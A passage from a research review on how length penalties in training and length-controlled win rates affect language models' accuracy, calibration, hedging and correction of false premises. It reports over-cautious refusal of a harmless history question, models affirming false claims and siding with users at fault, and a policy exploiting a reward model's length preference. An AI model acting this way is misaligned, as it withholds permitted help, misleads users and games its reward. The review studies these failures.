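| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53, 0.58] | 0.52 [0.47, 0.57] | 0.41 [0.29, 0.52] |
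| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 [0.23, 0.28] | 0.30 [0.26, 0.34] | 0.41 [0.32, 0.50] |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 [0.71, 0.74] | 0.71 [0.67, 0.74] | 0.65 [0.62, 0.69] |
| Right answers that became wrong after a challenge | 0.65 | 0.58 [0.52, 0.64] | 0.65 [0.59, 0.70] | 0.60 [0.54, 0.66] |

With a length penalty of λ = 8, the policy became less accurate and more confident, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Lamparth and colleagues report all these changes as statistically significant. Ordinary training on this reward model did not cause them, since confidence, accuracy and calibration barely changed from the starting model in the runs without a penalty (λ = 0). With λ = 4 the changes were smaller, and the intervals overlap with those for λ = 0. The flattery results show no consistent trend.

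MMLU accuracy held steady throughout. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty made responses 17% shorter with no downside.

### Where the calibration loss came from

Most of the rise in ECE came from lower accuracy. Without a penalty, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 (0.80 − 0.56). With a penalty of λ = 8, the gap was 0.43 (0.84 − 0.41). Of the 0.19 increase, 0.15 came from lower accuracy and 0.04 from higher confidence.

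Calling the model overconfident is still fair, because a well-calibrated model that knew less would have stated lower confidence. But the figures mainly show that the model got worse at trivia without lowering its confidence to match, not that it kept its knowledge and stopped expressing doubt.

The fall in AUROC is better evidence that stated confidence itself became less useful, since AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks right answers against wrong ones. Lowering all the stated confidences by the same amount would reduce the ECE, but it would leave AUROC at 0.65 and accuracy at 0.41. Lamparth and colleagues contrast their result with that of Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that preference training distorted a model's internal answer probabilities, but that a single rescaling largely repaired them.

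#### How certain the accuracy loss is

The accuracy interval at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error for a single run would be about 0.03 either way, so the four runs must have differed widely in accuracy. Four runs are too few to tell whether a large loss of accuracy is typical or whether training occasionally goes badly wrong. Even the top of the interval is slightly below the accuracy without a penalty.

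#### Whether the penalty was too strong

The unpenalized policies wrote only 12 tokens more than the starting model, partly because training cut off every response at 256 tokens. The λ = 4 runs finished at 188 tokens, close to the starting model's 192, and λ = 8 pushed the length down to 170. If a length correction is meant to cancel the growth that training causes, λ = 4 came close to doing so without the clear damage that appeared when the penalty made responses shorter than they had been before training.

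The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about overcorrection than about length correction in general. If a policy would otherwise double the length of its responses, as the earlier DPO models did, a penalty might remove a lot of padding before it affected anything useful.

#### What happened to hedges and abstention

The researchers did not count hedges in the ordinary responses, and the trivia prompt allowed only a guess and a probability, not hedges. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the 34 missing tokens were hedges, useful details or compliments.

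Lamparth and colleagues also did not count abstentions. They consider a rise in abstention unlikely to explain the results, because rescaling the confidence scores would not remove the losses in accuracy and AUROC, and because the judge compared answers with a reference. Neither point rules it out, since "I don't know" would not match the reference and would be marked wrong. The rise in stated confidence is better evidence against this explanation, because a model that declined more questions would probably report lower confidence.

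At λ = 8, ECE is 0.41, slightly below the 0.43 gap between average confidence and accuracy. ECE cannot be smaller than that gap if ECE and average confidence cover the same answers, and the difference is too large to come from rounding. Some responses may have lacked a usable probability and counted towards accuracy but not ECE, in which case some of the lost accuracy may reflect responses in the wrong format. The mismatch could also come from how the researchers computed ECE within each group.

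#### Whether bias substitution explains it

Lamparth and colleagues classify the λ = 8 result as harmful bias substitution, though their definition does not require one change to cause the other. Without the 0.04 rise in confidence, the same loss of accuracy would count as overcorrection.

The proposed mechanism is plausible, given how reward models respond to stated confidence. An audit by Wang and colleagues (2026), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, also found that this reward model rewards several features that a stronger AI judge disfavors, including invented supporting details, but the audit did not measure confidence. Lamparth and colleagues say they did not directly test whether the trained policy's rewards depended more on confidence. They propose comparing reward with stated confidence among responses to the same prompt, with length held constant.

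Despite these objections, the experiment does show that, in this setup, a strong length penalty damaged factual accuracy and calibration, while the same training without a penalty did not. The damage did not show up on a multiple-choice test. The experiment does not establish that the penalty removed hedges or that a milder one would do similar harm. Because it used only one three-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, its figures are a poor basis for predicting the effect on a much larger model.

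### Refusals under a length penalty

The over-cautious refusals in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seem at first to point the other way. The researchers trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using PPO and this length-adjusted reward:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \left(1 - \frac{|y|}{N}\right)\sigma$$

Here $|y|$ is the response length, $\sigma$ is a running average of the spread of rewards, and $N$ is 250 for dialogue, so each extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.4 standard deviations. Because the penalty scales with $\sigma$, its strength stays comparable across reward models, unlike that of a penalty with a fixed λ.

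The penalty made training more stable than ordinary PPO but did not prevent the late decline in win rates. In one example from Miao and colleagues, a user asked how serial killers avoided capture for so long in the 1970s and 1980s. The penalized model declined to discuss "sensitive, inappropriate, or unethical topics", although the question is a harmless one about history.

In this example, the penalty appears to have shortened the refusal rather than caused it. The model trained with ordinary PPO also refused the question and urged the user to seek professional help, in a response more than twice as long.

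Comparing the two models' refusal rates would show whether the penalty also made refusals more frequent. It would not measure calibration, because declining a question for safety reasons is different from being unsure of the answer.

### Penalties on reasoning traces

Much more research has tested length penalties on reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before their final answer. Developers shorten these traces mainly to save computing time. The results are more favorable than in the GRPO experiment, though they vary with the model and the method.

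Shorter reasoning traces contain far fewer signs of hesitation. *ExpThink* (2026), a method for compressing reasoning, cut words and phrases such as "wait", "however" and "not sure" by 78.8%, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. The number of reasoning steps fell by 63.1%, which explains part of the drop, and hesitation per step fell by about 43%. The paper calls this a cut in unnecessary hedging, but most of the listed words mark a change of direction in the reasoning, and "wait" in a trace does not tell the user how far to trust the final answer.

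Wrong answers also tend to have the longest traces. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) studied two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, wrong responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000. The researchers then trained the models to prefer shorter responses, whether or not they were correct. Accuracy held up fairly well, and most of the reduction in length came from wrong responses, though correct ones also became 10% to 25% shorter.

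This supports the view that a length correction can remove mostly unproductive text. But if wrong responses shrink the most, a long trace becomes a weaker sign of error, and wrong answers may look as assured as right ones.

#### Admitting that a question has no answer

Some studies test directly whether models with shorter reasoning still recognize what they cannot answer. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, gave models passages with questions that the passages did not answer, and counted how often each model acknowledged this. These are some of their results:

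| Starting model | Method of shortening | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | L1 | 51.0% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | Thinkless | 53.2% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | L1 | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3, 8B | L1 | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| QwQ-Preview, 32B | O1-Pruner | 67.4% | 73.0% |

L1 trains a model to reason within a requested length, Thinkless trains it to choose between short and long reasoning, and O1-Pruner rewards shorter reasoning that stays accurate. With L1, the smallest model lost 16.4 points, the middle one lost 3.8 and the largest gained 3.2. This suggests larger models may lose less from shorter reasoning, but the three models also had different prior training.

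The L1 version of Qwen3 8B admitted more often that a question had no answer, but its rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 68.8% to 58.8%. Zeng and colleagues also used DPO to train a version with shorter reasoning, this time taking safety and truthfulness into account. It stayed within 4 points of the original model on both tests, so the large loss of safety was avoidable.

A reward can also encourage abstention directly. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) trained models on questions, about 60% of which had no definite answer, often because a necessary fact was missing. The paper counted "I don't know", hedging and requests for clarification as abstention. Before training, the models wrote at least as much on questions without a definite answer as on answerable ones, although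 they identified what was missing within about the first quarter of the trace.

Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded correct outcomes and penalized only the reasoning that came after the model had worked out whether it had enough information. This reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened reasoning traces by 44%, while the models kept their ability to answer. The researchers thus found that models can become both briefer and better at abstaining when the reward counts a justified abstention as correct.

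Shorter reasoning can also describe more faithfully how a model reached its answer. Researchers trained small open models on mathematics with a penalty on the length of correct solutions, and the models' reasoning also became shorter on exam questions that contained a hint. When the hint had changed a model's answer, the shorter reasoning more often included a statement that the answer depended on the hint. This faithfulness concerns what influenced an answer, so it can improve without any change in how well stated confidence matches accuracy.

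### Why reasoning and final answers respond differently

Training on reasoning usually rewards a correct final answer, which a program or a judge can check. A model can drop "wait" ten times and still earn the full reward, but if it drops a necessary step, it gets the answer wrong and loses the reward. In preference training, the reward for keeping a caveat depends on the reward model's score. If that score gives the caveat too little credit, nothing else in the reward encourages the policy to keep it.

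The amount of text a model can cut without shortening its answer also differs. If a model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, a 17% cut removes 544 tokens, all of which can come from the reasoning. The policies in the GRPO experiment wrote about 200 tokens with no separate reasoning trace, so a 17% cut had to come from the text that users read.

A reward for correct answers scores "12" and "probably 12" the same, and it counts "I don't know" as wrong unless the training data includes questions for which that is the right response. If the length penalty covers the whole output, the hedge in "probably 12" slightly lowers the total reward without raising the score for correctness. A reasoning model could therefore stay accurate while its final answers lost their hedges, and a study that counts hesitation only in the reasoning trace would not detect the change.

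## Do short answers still correct false premises?

Premise corrections are harder to shorten than hedges. A hedge can be a single word, but a correction has to identify the false premise, deny it and state what is true. An answer that accepts the premise can leave all of this out.

### How short a correction can be

Here are four possible answers to the question of how old Einstein was when he learned calculus "after" failing mathematics at school:

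| Answer | Words | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Fifteen." | 1 | An age |
| "He never failed mathematics." | 4 | The premise is false |
| "He never failed mathematics; he excelled at it." | 8 | The premise is false, and what is true instead |
| "He never failed mathematics; he excelled at it, and learned calculus by about 15." | 14 | All of this and the age |

The bare denial is only three words longer than "Fifteen." With a per-token penalty of λ = 8, and one token per word, it loses 0.24 points more, and the full answer loses 1.04 points more. A length penalty therefore mostly penalizes what follows the denial, which still matters to a user who wanted to know the age.

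An answer can also avoid an error without correcting it. "Fifteen" contains nothing false, but the user goes on believing that Einstein failed mathematics.

### Concise prompts in the Phare benchmark

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) used *Phare*, a set of safety tests from the company Giskard, to test how 17 models handle questions based on satire and misinformation. The questions come from satirical sites such as The Onion and from ironic forum posts, in English, French and Spanish. One question is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. In the sample answer, a model names Italy, describes a secret agreement between the two governments and cites Le Monde.

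The researchers compared neutral system prompts, which told the model to answer the user's questions, with concise ones, which asked for an answer "in a few words" or "briefly". Each model gave about 430 answers under the neutral prompts and 446 under the concise ones. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether an answer presented the satirical story as fact.

Concise prompts significantly lowered the scores of 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. The 11 included GPT-4o, Mistral Large and all three Claude models. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were among the six whose scores did not change significantly.

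AI judges often prefer longer answers, so they might have marked the short ones down unfairly. To check, the researchers reviewed 50 judgments from each condition by hand and found three errors in each, all in the same direction. With samples this small, they could have missed a difference in error rates of up to about nine percentage points. Judge bias is therefore unlikely to explain the largest drops, but it could account for part of the smaller ones.

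Giskard's own explanation, in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), is that a good rebuttal has to acknowledge the false premise, explain the error and give accurate information, and models told to be brief "simply don't have the space".

But Phare's judges required much less than that. An answer passed if it said that the event never happened, or even that the model was not aware of it. The six-word answer "No country has such a plan" would have satisfied both the judges and the system prompt. Lack of room can explain why a short answer leaves out the explanation, but not why it names Italy.

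### Lack of room or the instruction itself

In a later experiment, *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) directly varied how much room models had to answer. They wrote 300 requests that each contain a false claim, such as one asking what was new about Tesla's Model S at its 2008 launch (the car launched in 2012). They then added typical workplace instructions and counted how often six models went along with the claim. An AI judge, given the error in each request, also recorded whether the answer contained any hedge or disclaimer.

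The figures below are simple averages over the six models:

| Added to the request | Went along without a hedge | Went along with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Request for brevity | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Output format, such as LaTeX | 5.2% | 11.2% |
| Length limit | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Instruction to add nothing else | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| All components combined | 34.4% | 2.1% |

A length limit raised the share of answers that went along with a false claim from about 5% to 12%. Asking for a particular format instead raised it to 16%, so length limits are not unusual in weakening corrections. But the length limit also reduced hedging. When models went along with a false claim, they hedged in about two-thirds of cases under the plain request or the format instruction, but in only about one in nine under a length limit. This is some of the most direct evidence that pressure for brevity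 removes expressions of doubt, although the hedged answers are a small share of the total.

The effect also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted the false premise without hedging in 3.3% of plain requests and 24.7% of those with a length limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so, and Qwen3.5 did so in 0.7% of both kinds of request. Short answers can therefore still correct false premises, at least in some models.

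Chen and colleagues next varied the limit from 50 to 3,000 words for four of the models. These requests also discouraged extra commentary. The table gives the share of answers that went along without a hedge:

| Length limit | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 14.7% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 29.7% |
| 50 words | 29.3% | 18.3% | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| 500 words | 29.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% | 35.0% |
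| 3,000 words | 39.5% | 11.7% | 19.6% | 42.3% |

Gemini and DeepSeek went along with false premises more often under a 3,000-word limit than under a 50-word limit. Since 3,000 words leaves ample room for a correction, lack of room can't be the problem for these two models. A word count may instead suggest that the user wants a finished text, which the model then supplies. Lack of room is a better explanation for GPT-5.1, whose rate was almost the same with a 3,000-word limit as with no limit.

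Instructions about caveats had a much larger effect than instructions about length. With a 50-word limit and no instruction discouraging commentary, the four models accepted the false premise without hedging 10% to 26% of the time. When they were also told to state the claim as fact and leave out caveats, the range was 55% to 97%.

Ignorance explains little of this, because the eight models in the main experiment corrected 80% to 99% of the claims when asked without the added instructions. In the paper's headline result, the added instructions suppressed 19% to 90% of those corrections, depending on the model. A correction counted as suppressed if the model went along with the false claim in any of up to ten versions of the request, so the lower rates in the tables better estimate how often this happens in a single conversation.

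Some of the lost corrections also came back without any change to the length instructions. The researchers retested 134 requests where Qwen3.5-9B had gone along with a false claim it could correct. Adding an instruction to check facts got it to correct 20.5% of them. Shifting its internal activations towards those it had when correcting errors raised this to 58.2%, but lowered its accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 77.6% to 61.0%.

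### Newer models and hidden reasoning

Giskard released a second version of Phare in December 2025, with newer models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports little or no improvement in resistance to hallucination over models from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at rejecting a false claim when a user stated it openly, but no better when the question took it for granted. The release does not compare concise and neutral prompts again, so it does not show whether concise prompts still reduce newer models' resistance to hallucination as much.

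Reasoning does seem to help when researchers compare a model with itself. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) asked about false claims in five ways, from questions that assumed nothing to ones that strongly assumed the claim was true. These are the accuracy figures for the strongest assumption:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 26.0% (low effort), 29.6% (medium effort) |
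| Qwen3 8B | 36.5% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.5% | 52.9% |

Berenstein compares models that also differ in their training, so the comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning itself. For gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort provided about three-quarters of the gain from medium effort. A length correction might therefore lose few premise corrections if it only shortens the reasoning, but it could lose many if it eliminates the reasoning. The final answer could stay short in either case.

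### Answers that side with the user

Disagreeing with a user can take extra words even when no simple fact is in dispute. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 model answers to Reddit users judged at fault in a personal conflict. An AI judge labelled 39% of the answers as endorsing the poster, and these were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest after adjustment (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). The endorsing answers were shorter on average for six of the eight models.

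At roughly four characters per token, the difference is about 31 tokens. A penalty of λ = 8 would therefore give the typical endorsing answer a 2.5-point advantage, which the reward model would have to offset by scoring the disagreement higher.

Answers were only 15 characters shorter when the model's separate verdict cleared the poster, with an interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer. The verdict and the endorsement label agreed on only 72% of answers. A model can return a verdict that someone is at fault when asked directly, yet write a supportive answer to the same post.

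These data are observational, and an answer may be short for reasons unrelated to whether it endorses the poster. Training experiments have had mixed results. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained models on warmer conversations, and the models became more agreeable while their answers shrank from 877 to 734 characters. Beigi and colleagues (2026), also cited there, found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's preference for long answers also became more sycophantic, so removing that preference might reduce flattery.

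### Where brevity improves accuracy

Brevity can also make answers more accurate. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five standard tests and picked out the 115 on which small models beat large ones. Four large and three small models then answered those problems again, limited to 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension.

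The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 percentage points. The large models' median answer length fell from 197 to 78 tokens. Hakim's explanation is that large models introduce mistakes by elaborating too much on simple problems.

The benefit depended on the task. The table shows how far the small models were ahead, in percentage points, with negative numbers where the large models did better:

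| Test | No word limit | Word limit |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics exams) | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 23.5 | 24.3 |

Brevity helped most on self-contained problems with one short answer. It did not help on BoolQ, where Hakim suggests that models need the extra words to combine information from different sentences. The limit for reading comprehension was also much tighter, which could explain part of the difference. Asking for only the final answer, with no reasoning, lowered accuracy for both large and small models, so some reasoning was still useful.

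The 26.3-point gain is weak evidence about ordinary questions, because Hakim selected problems on which the large models had done poorly. The models always chose their most likely next word, so repeating the original prompt would tend to reproduce the same failures. Almost any change of prompt could then look helpful, and the experiment did not include a reworded prompt without a request for brevity. If word limits made no difference to the other 1,370 problems, the average gain across the full set would be about 2 points. Hakim also calls the reduction in the gap between large and small models an upper-bound estimate.

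None of this contradicts Phare. Going straight to the answer is a mistake when a question has a false premise, but Hakim's questions contain no deliberate false premises, so a model loses nothing by answering them directly.

### What instructions can show about training

When a user or developer asks for brevity in a prompt, they express a preference without changing the model's weights. The model may interpret "briefly" to mean that a direct answer matters more than a correction. A length penalty changes the weights during training, so it affects the answers that every later user gets, including those who never ask for a short one.

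Training could turn out better or worse than the prompt experiments suggest, because the result depends on how the reward model scores a correction, which those experiments do not measure. In an invented example, the reward model adds 0.5 points for any correction, the penalty is λ = 8 and β is 1. Compared with "Fifteen", training then makes the four-word denial 1.3 times as likely as before and the 14-word answer 0.58 times as likely, so the policy learns to correct more tersely. If the reward model gives no credit for corrections, even the four-word denial becomes rarer.

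Training can also damage a model's knowledge, as the fall in trivia accuracy under a strong length penalty suggests. If training erases the Model S launch date, the model cannot correct a false date even in a long answer. Prompt experiments avoid this problem because the same model answers in both conditions.

Preference training may be a poor way to teach premise correction in any case. Lamparth and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that models' habit of accepting a user's flawed premise was especially hard to correct with DPO. Berenstein found almost no link between a model's rating in human head-to-head comparisons and its resistance to misinformation, and suggests that people prefer models that do not contradict them.

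No one appears to have published a dedicated false-premise test on a model trained with a length correction. The closest result comes from the GRPO experiment, where a length penalty did not significantly change how often the policy abandoned a correct answer after a user challenged it. That test challenges an answer the model has already given, so it doesn't measure whether the model corrects a false premise in the question.

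Researchers could run the missing test fairly simply by giving the 300 requests from *Knowing but Not Correcting*, without the added instructions, to a starting model and to versions of it trained with and without a length penalty. They would also need to test whether a model that stopped correcting errors could still answer separate questions about the underlying facts correctly.

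## Do length-controlled win rates reward dropping caveats?

Developers often compare chatbots by win rates from AI judges. These judges tend to favor long answers, so evaluators correct the win rates for length. Like an exact length correction in training, this removes the bonus a caveat earns by making an answer longer but keeps any penalty for expressing doubt. A length-controlled win rate can therefore reward a model for dropping caveats. Whether it does depends on the judge, which answers contain the caveats, and what else the model leaves out when it writes less.

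### How the length control works

The best-known length-controlled win rate comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval contains 805 everyday instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

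Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{|z_m|-|z_b|}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term is the difference in general strength between the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$. In the length term, $|z_m|$ and $|z_b|$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference across instructions, and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function reduces the effect of each additional increase in length. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, and a difference of three gives just under 1. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values allow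 that difficulty to affect models differently.

They first fit all the models together to estimate $\gamma_x$. Keeping those values fixed, they estimate $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each model separately, so a new entry on the leaderboard does not change the old scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

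The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

### The original evidence

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. These are the results for four of the six models, with each raw win rate followed by the length-controlled one:

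| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

Length control nearly removed the benefit of verbosity for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, but much of it remained for the other two. In all six models, the concise version still had the lowest controlled score. Cutting words did not improve scores on this metric, which counts against the simplest form of the worry about caveats. But a model asked to be concise cuts many kinds of content, so the result does not show what happens when it drops only its caveats.

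Dubois and colleagues also compared the resulting rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Correcting for length raised the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). At the time, the Arena did not correct its own rankings for length, so the improvement suggests that the AI judge favored length more than people did. The correlation is little evidence of how the judge treats caveats, because a judge could penalize hedging in every model's answers without changing the models' order much.

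### What happens to a caveat

Suppose a model ties with the baseline, so its model and instruction terms are zero. It then adds caveats to every answer, making each one half a standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If $\phi$ is 0.6, the extra length adds 0.6 × tanh(0.5), or 0.28, to the log-odds, the quantity inside $\sigma$. Suppose the judge also deducts 0.2 for the hedging. These values are invented, but AI judges tend to mark down doubtful wording, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that these judges add to the penalty that ordinary benchmarks already place on admitting uncertainty.

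| What the model adds | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Padding of the same length | 56.9% | 50.0% |
| Caveats the judge dislikes (−0.2) | 51.9% | 45.0% |
| Caveats the judge dislikes (−0.2) but finds informative (+0.3) | 59.3% | 52.5% |

For the caveats in the third row, the length bonus slightly outweighs the dislike, so the raw win rate rises to about 52%. Length control removes only the bonus, so the controlled win rate falls to 45%. A developer would therefore keep the caveats if choosing by the raw win rate, but drop them if choosing by the controlled one.

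The last row shows that this depends on the judge. If the judge rewards the information in a caveat more than it penalizes the doubt, the caveat raises both scores.

#### When only some answers have caveats

The example assumes that the regression estimates the effect of length correctly. But real models add caveats to only some answers, so length and hedging vary together. The length coefficient can then absorb part of the judge's reaction to the caveats, and setting the length term to zero removes that part too.

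Suppose the caveats appear in half the answers, with the same effects as before (+0.28 for length and −0.2 for hedging), and nothing else affects length. Removing only the length bonus would give a win rate of 47.5%. The regression gives something else, depending on which answers are as long as the baseline's:

| Answers that match the baseline's length | Raw win rate | Length bonus alone removed | Length-controlled win rate |
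|---|---|---|---|
| Those without caveats (the rest are longer) | 51.0% | 47.5% | 50.0% |
| Those with caveats (the rest are shorter) | 44.1% | 47.5% | 45.0% |

The length term is zero only for answers that match the baseline's length, so the regression applies the result for those answers to the whole set. If the length-matched answers are the ones without caveats, the judge's penalty for caveats disappears from the score, and dropping caveats doesn't raise it. If they are the ones with caveats, the score includes the penalty as though every answer had a caveat.

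Real answers also vary in length for other reasons. This helps the regression separate the two effects, so the errors should be smaller than in this example. On AlpacaEval, caveats may often bring an answer closer to the baseline's length, because the baseline's answers are long, averaging 2,049 characters compared with 1,388 for Claude 3 Opus. When they do, the controlled score would tend to exaggerate the judge's penalty for hedging.

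The length coefficient can also capture losses caused by missing content. Dubois and colleagues showed this with a deliberate attack, cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters except for good ones about as long as the baseline's. The cut answers lost, but the regression attributed the losses to length, so the altered set had a length-controlled win rate of 25.9% despite a raw rate of 3.7%. Adding a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%. A model that leaves out necessary caveats could benefit in the same way, though far less, if its short answers lose because the caveats are missing.

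### How much length still matters

Changing the length of a model's answers can still change its length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey word limits, then varied only the limit in the prompt. The length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of that difference may reflect quality, since an answer can be too short to be useful or too long to be clear. But a developer could gain several points just by tuning answer length to this metric.

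D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that the estimate also needs both long and short answers from each model. If a model always writes more than the baseline, none of its answers show how it would do at the baseline's length, so the regression has to extrapolate. AlpacaEval does not check for this.

They suspect that it distorted one of their own results. They trained Llama 3 8B to imitate a stronger model's answers, which made Llama's answers 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, the second-largest gain among 20 combinations of data and training method. On MixEval-Hard, a test with known correct answers, its average gain across training was only 0.5 points on one set of questions and 2.7 on another. They suggest prompting such models for shorter or longer answers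 to fill the gap in the data.

### Comparing answers of matched length

An alternative is to compare answers that are already similar in length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, base this on a theory of what judges reward. They split the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers length-independent qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer:

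$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

They measure information mass by conditional entropy, which is low for repetitive text. Three copies of GPT-4's answer in a row had the same information mass as the original and won less than half the time against it. Asking GPT-4 for more detail raised both information mass and the win rate. They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information.

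The AdapAlpaca benchmark has five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, all written by GPT-4, with one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band.

Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people with expertise in language models to compare answers. The results for concise answers are the most relevant to caveats:

| Model asked to be concise | People's win rate, ordinary baseline | Length-controlled win rate | People's win rate, matched reference |
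|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.7% | 25.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 9.2% | 31.0% | 8.6% |

The last column is a better standard than the first for judging the length-controlled metric, because the metric is meant to estimate what would happen at equal length, and the people in the first column saw answers of unequal length. Hu and colleagues take the gap between the first two columns as evidence that the metric is flawed, which is not quite fair. Compared with the last column, the controlled score was still too generous to concise answers, by about 6 points for GPT-4, 18 for Llama and 22 for Qwen.

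This is the best evidence here that length control penalizes omissions too little. However, the last column matches answers only loosely by length. A concise answer of 50 words could be compared with a reference of 150, so some of the people's preference may still reflect length. Hu and colleagues also did not record what the concise answers left out.

#### Whether a caveat counts as information

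A caveat such as "except for people with liver disease" adds new content, so it should increase information mass, but "probably" adds almost none, although it may be the most useful word in the answer. Entropy also does not measure relevance. Hu and colleagues asked for answers full of broad, unrelated details and kept their information mass close to that of the originals, yet these answers won far less often.

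The value of a caveat therefore depends mostly on desirability, which Hu and colleagues define as the probability that the judge accepts the answer. If the judge tends to reject answers that express doubt, a hedge lowers desirability even when the doubt is justified, and matching lengths does not remove that tendency.

Matching does change how a caveat affects an answer's win rate. An answer that stays in the same length band after gaining a 15-word caveat is compared with the same reference as before, so it keeps any length bonus. If answer lengths are spread evenly, such a caveat moves about 1 in 13 answers into the next band. An answer that grows from 195 to 210 words, for example, is then compared with a reference from a set averaging 355 words instead of 146. The longer set is much stronger, winning 47% of the time against AlpacaEval's usual baseline, compared with 21% for the shorter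 set. Narrower bands would make these jumps smaller but more frequent.

### Style control and current use

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses a similar regression on human votes. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) added answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists as style features in the Bradley-Terry model behind the rankings. Length had by far the largest effect. With style controlled, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

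Style control's length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Adding a 15-token caveat to one of two 30-token answers gives a value of 0.2, but adding it to one of two 500-token answers gives only 0.015. Style control therefore removes much more credit for a caveat in a short answer than in a long one.

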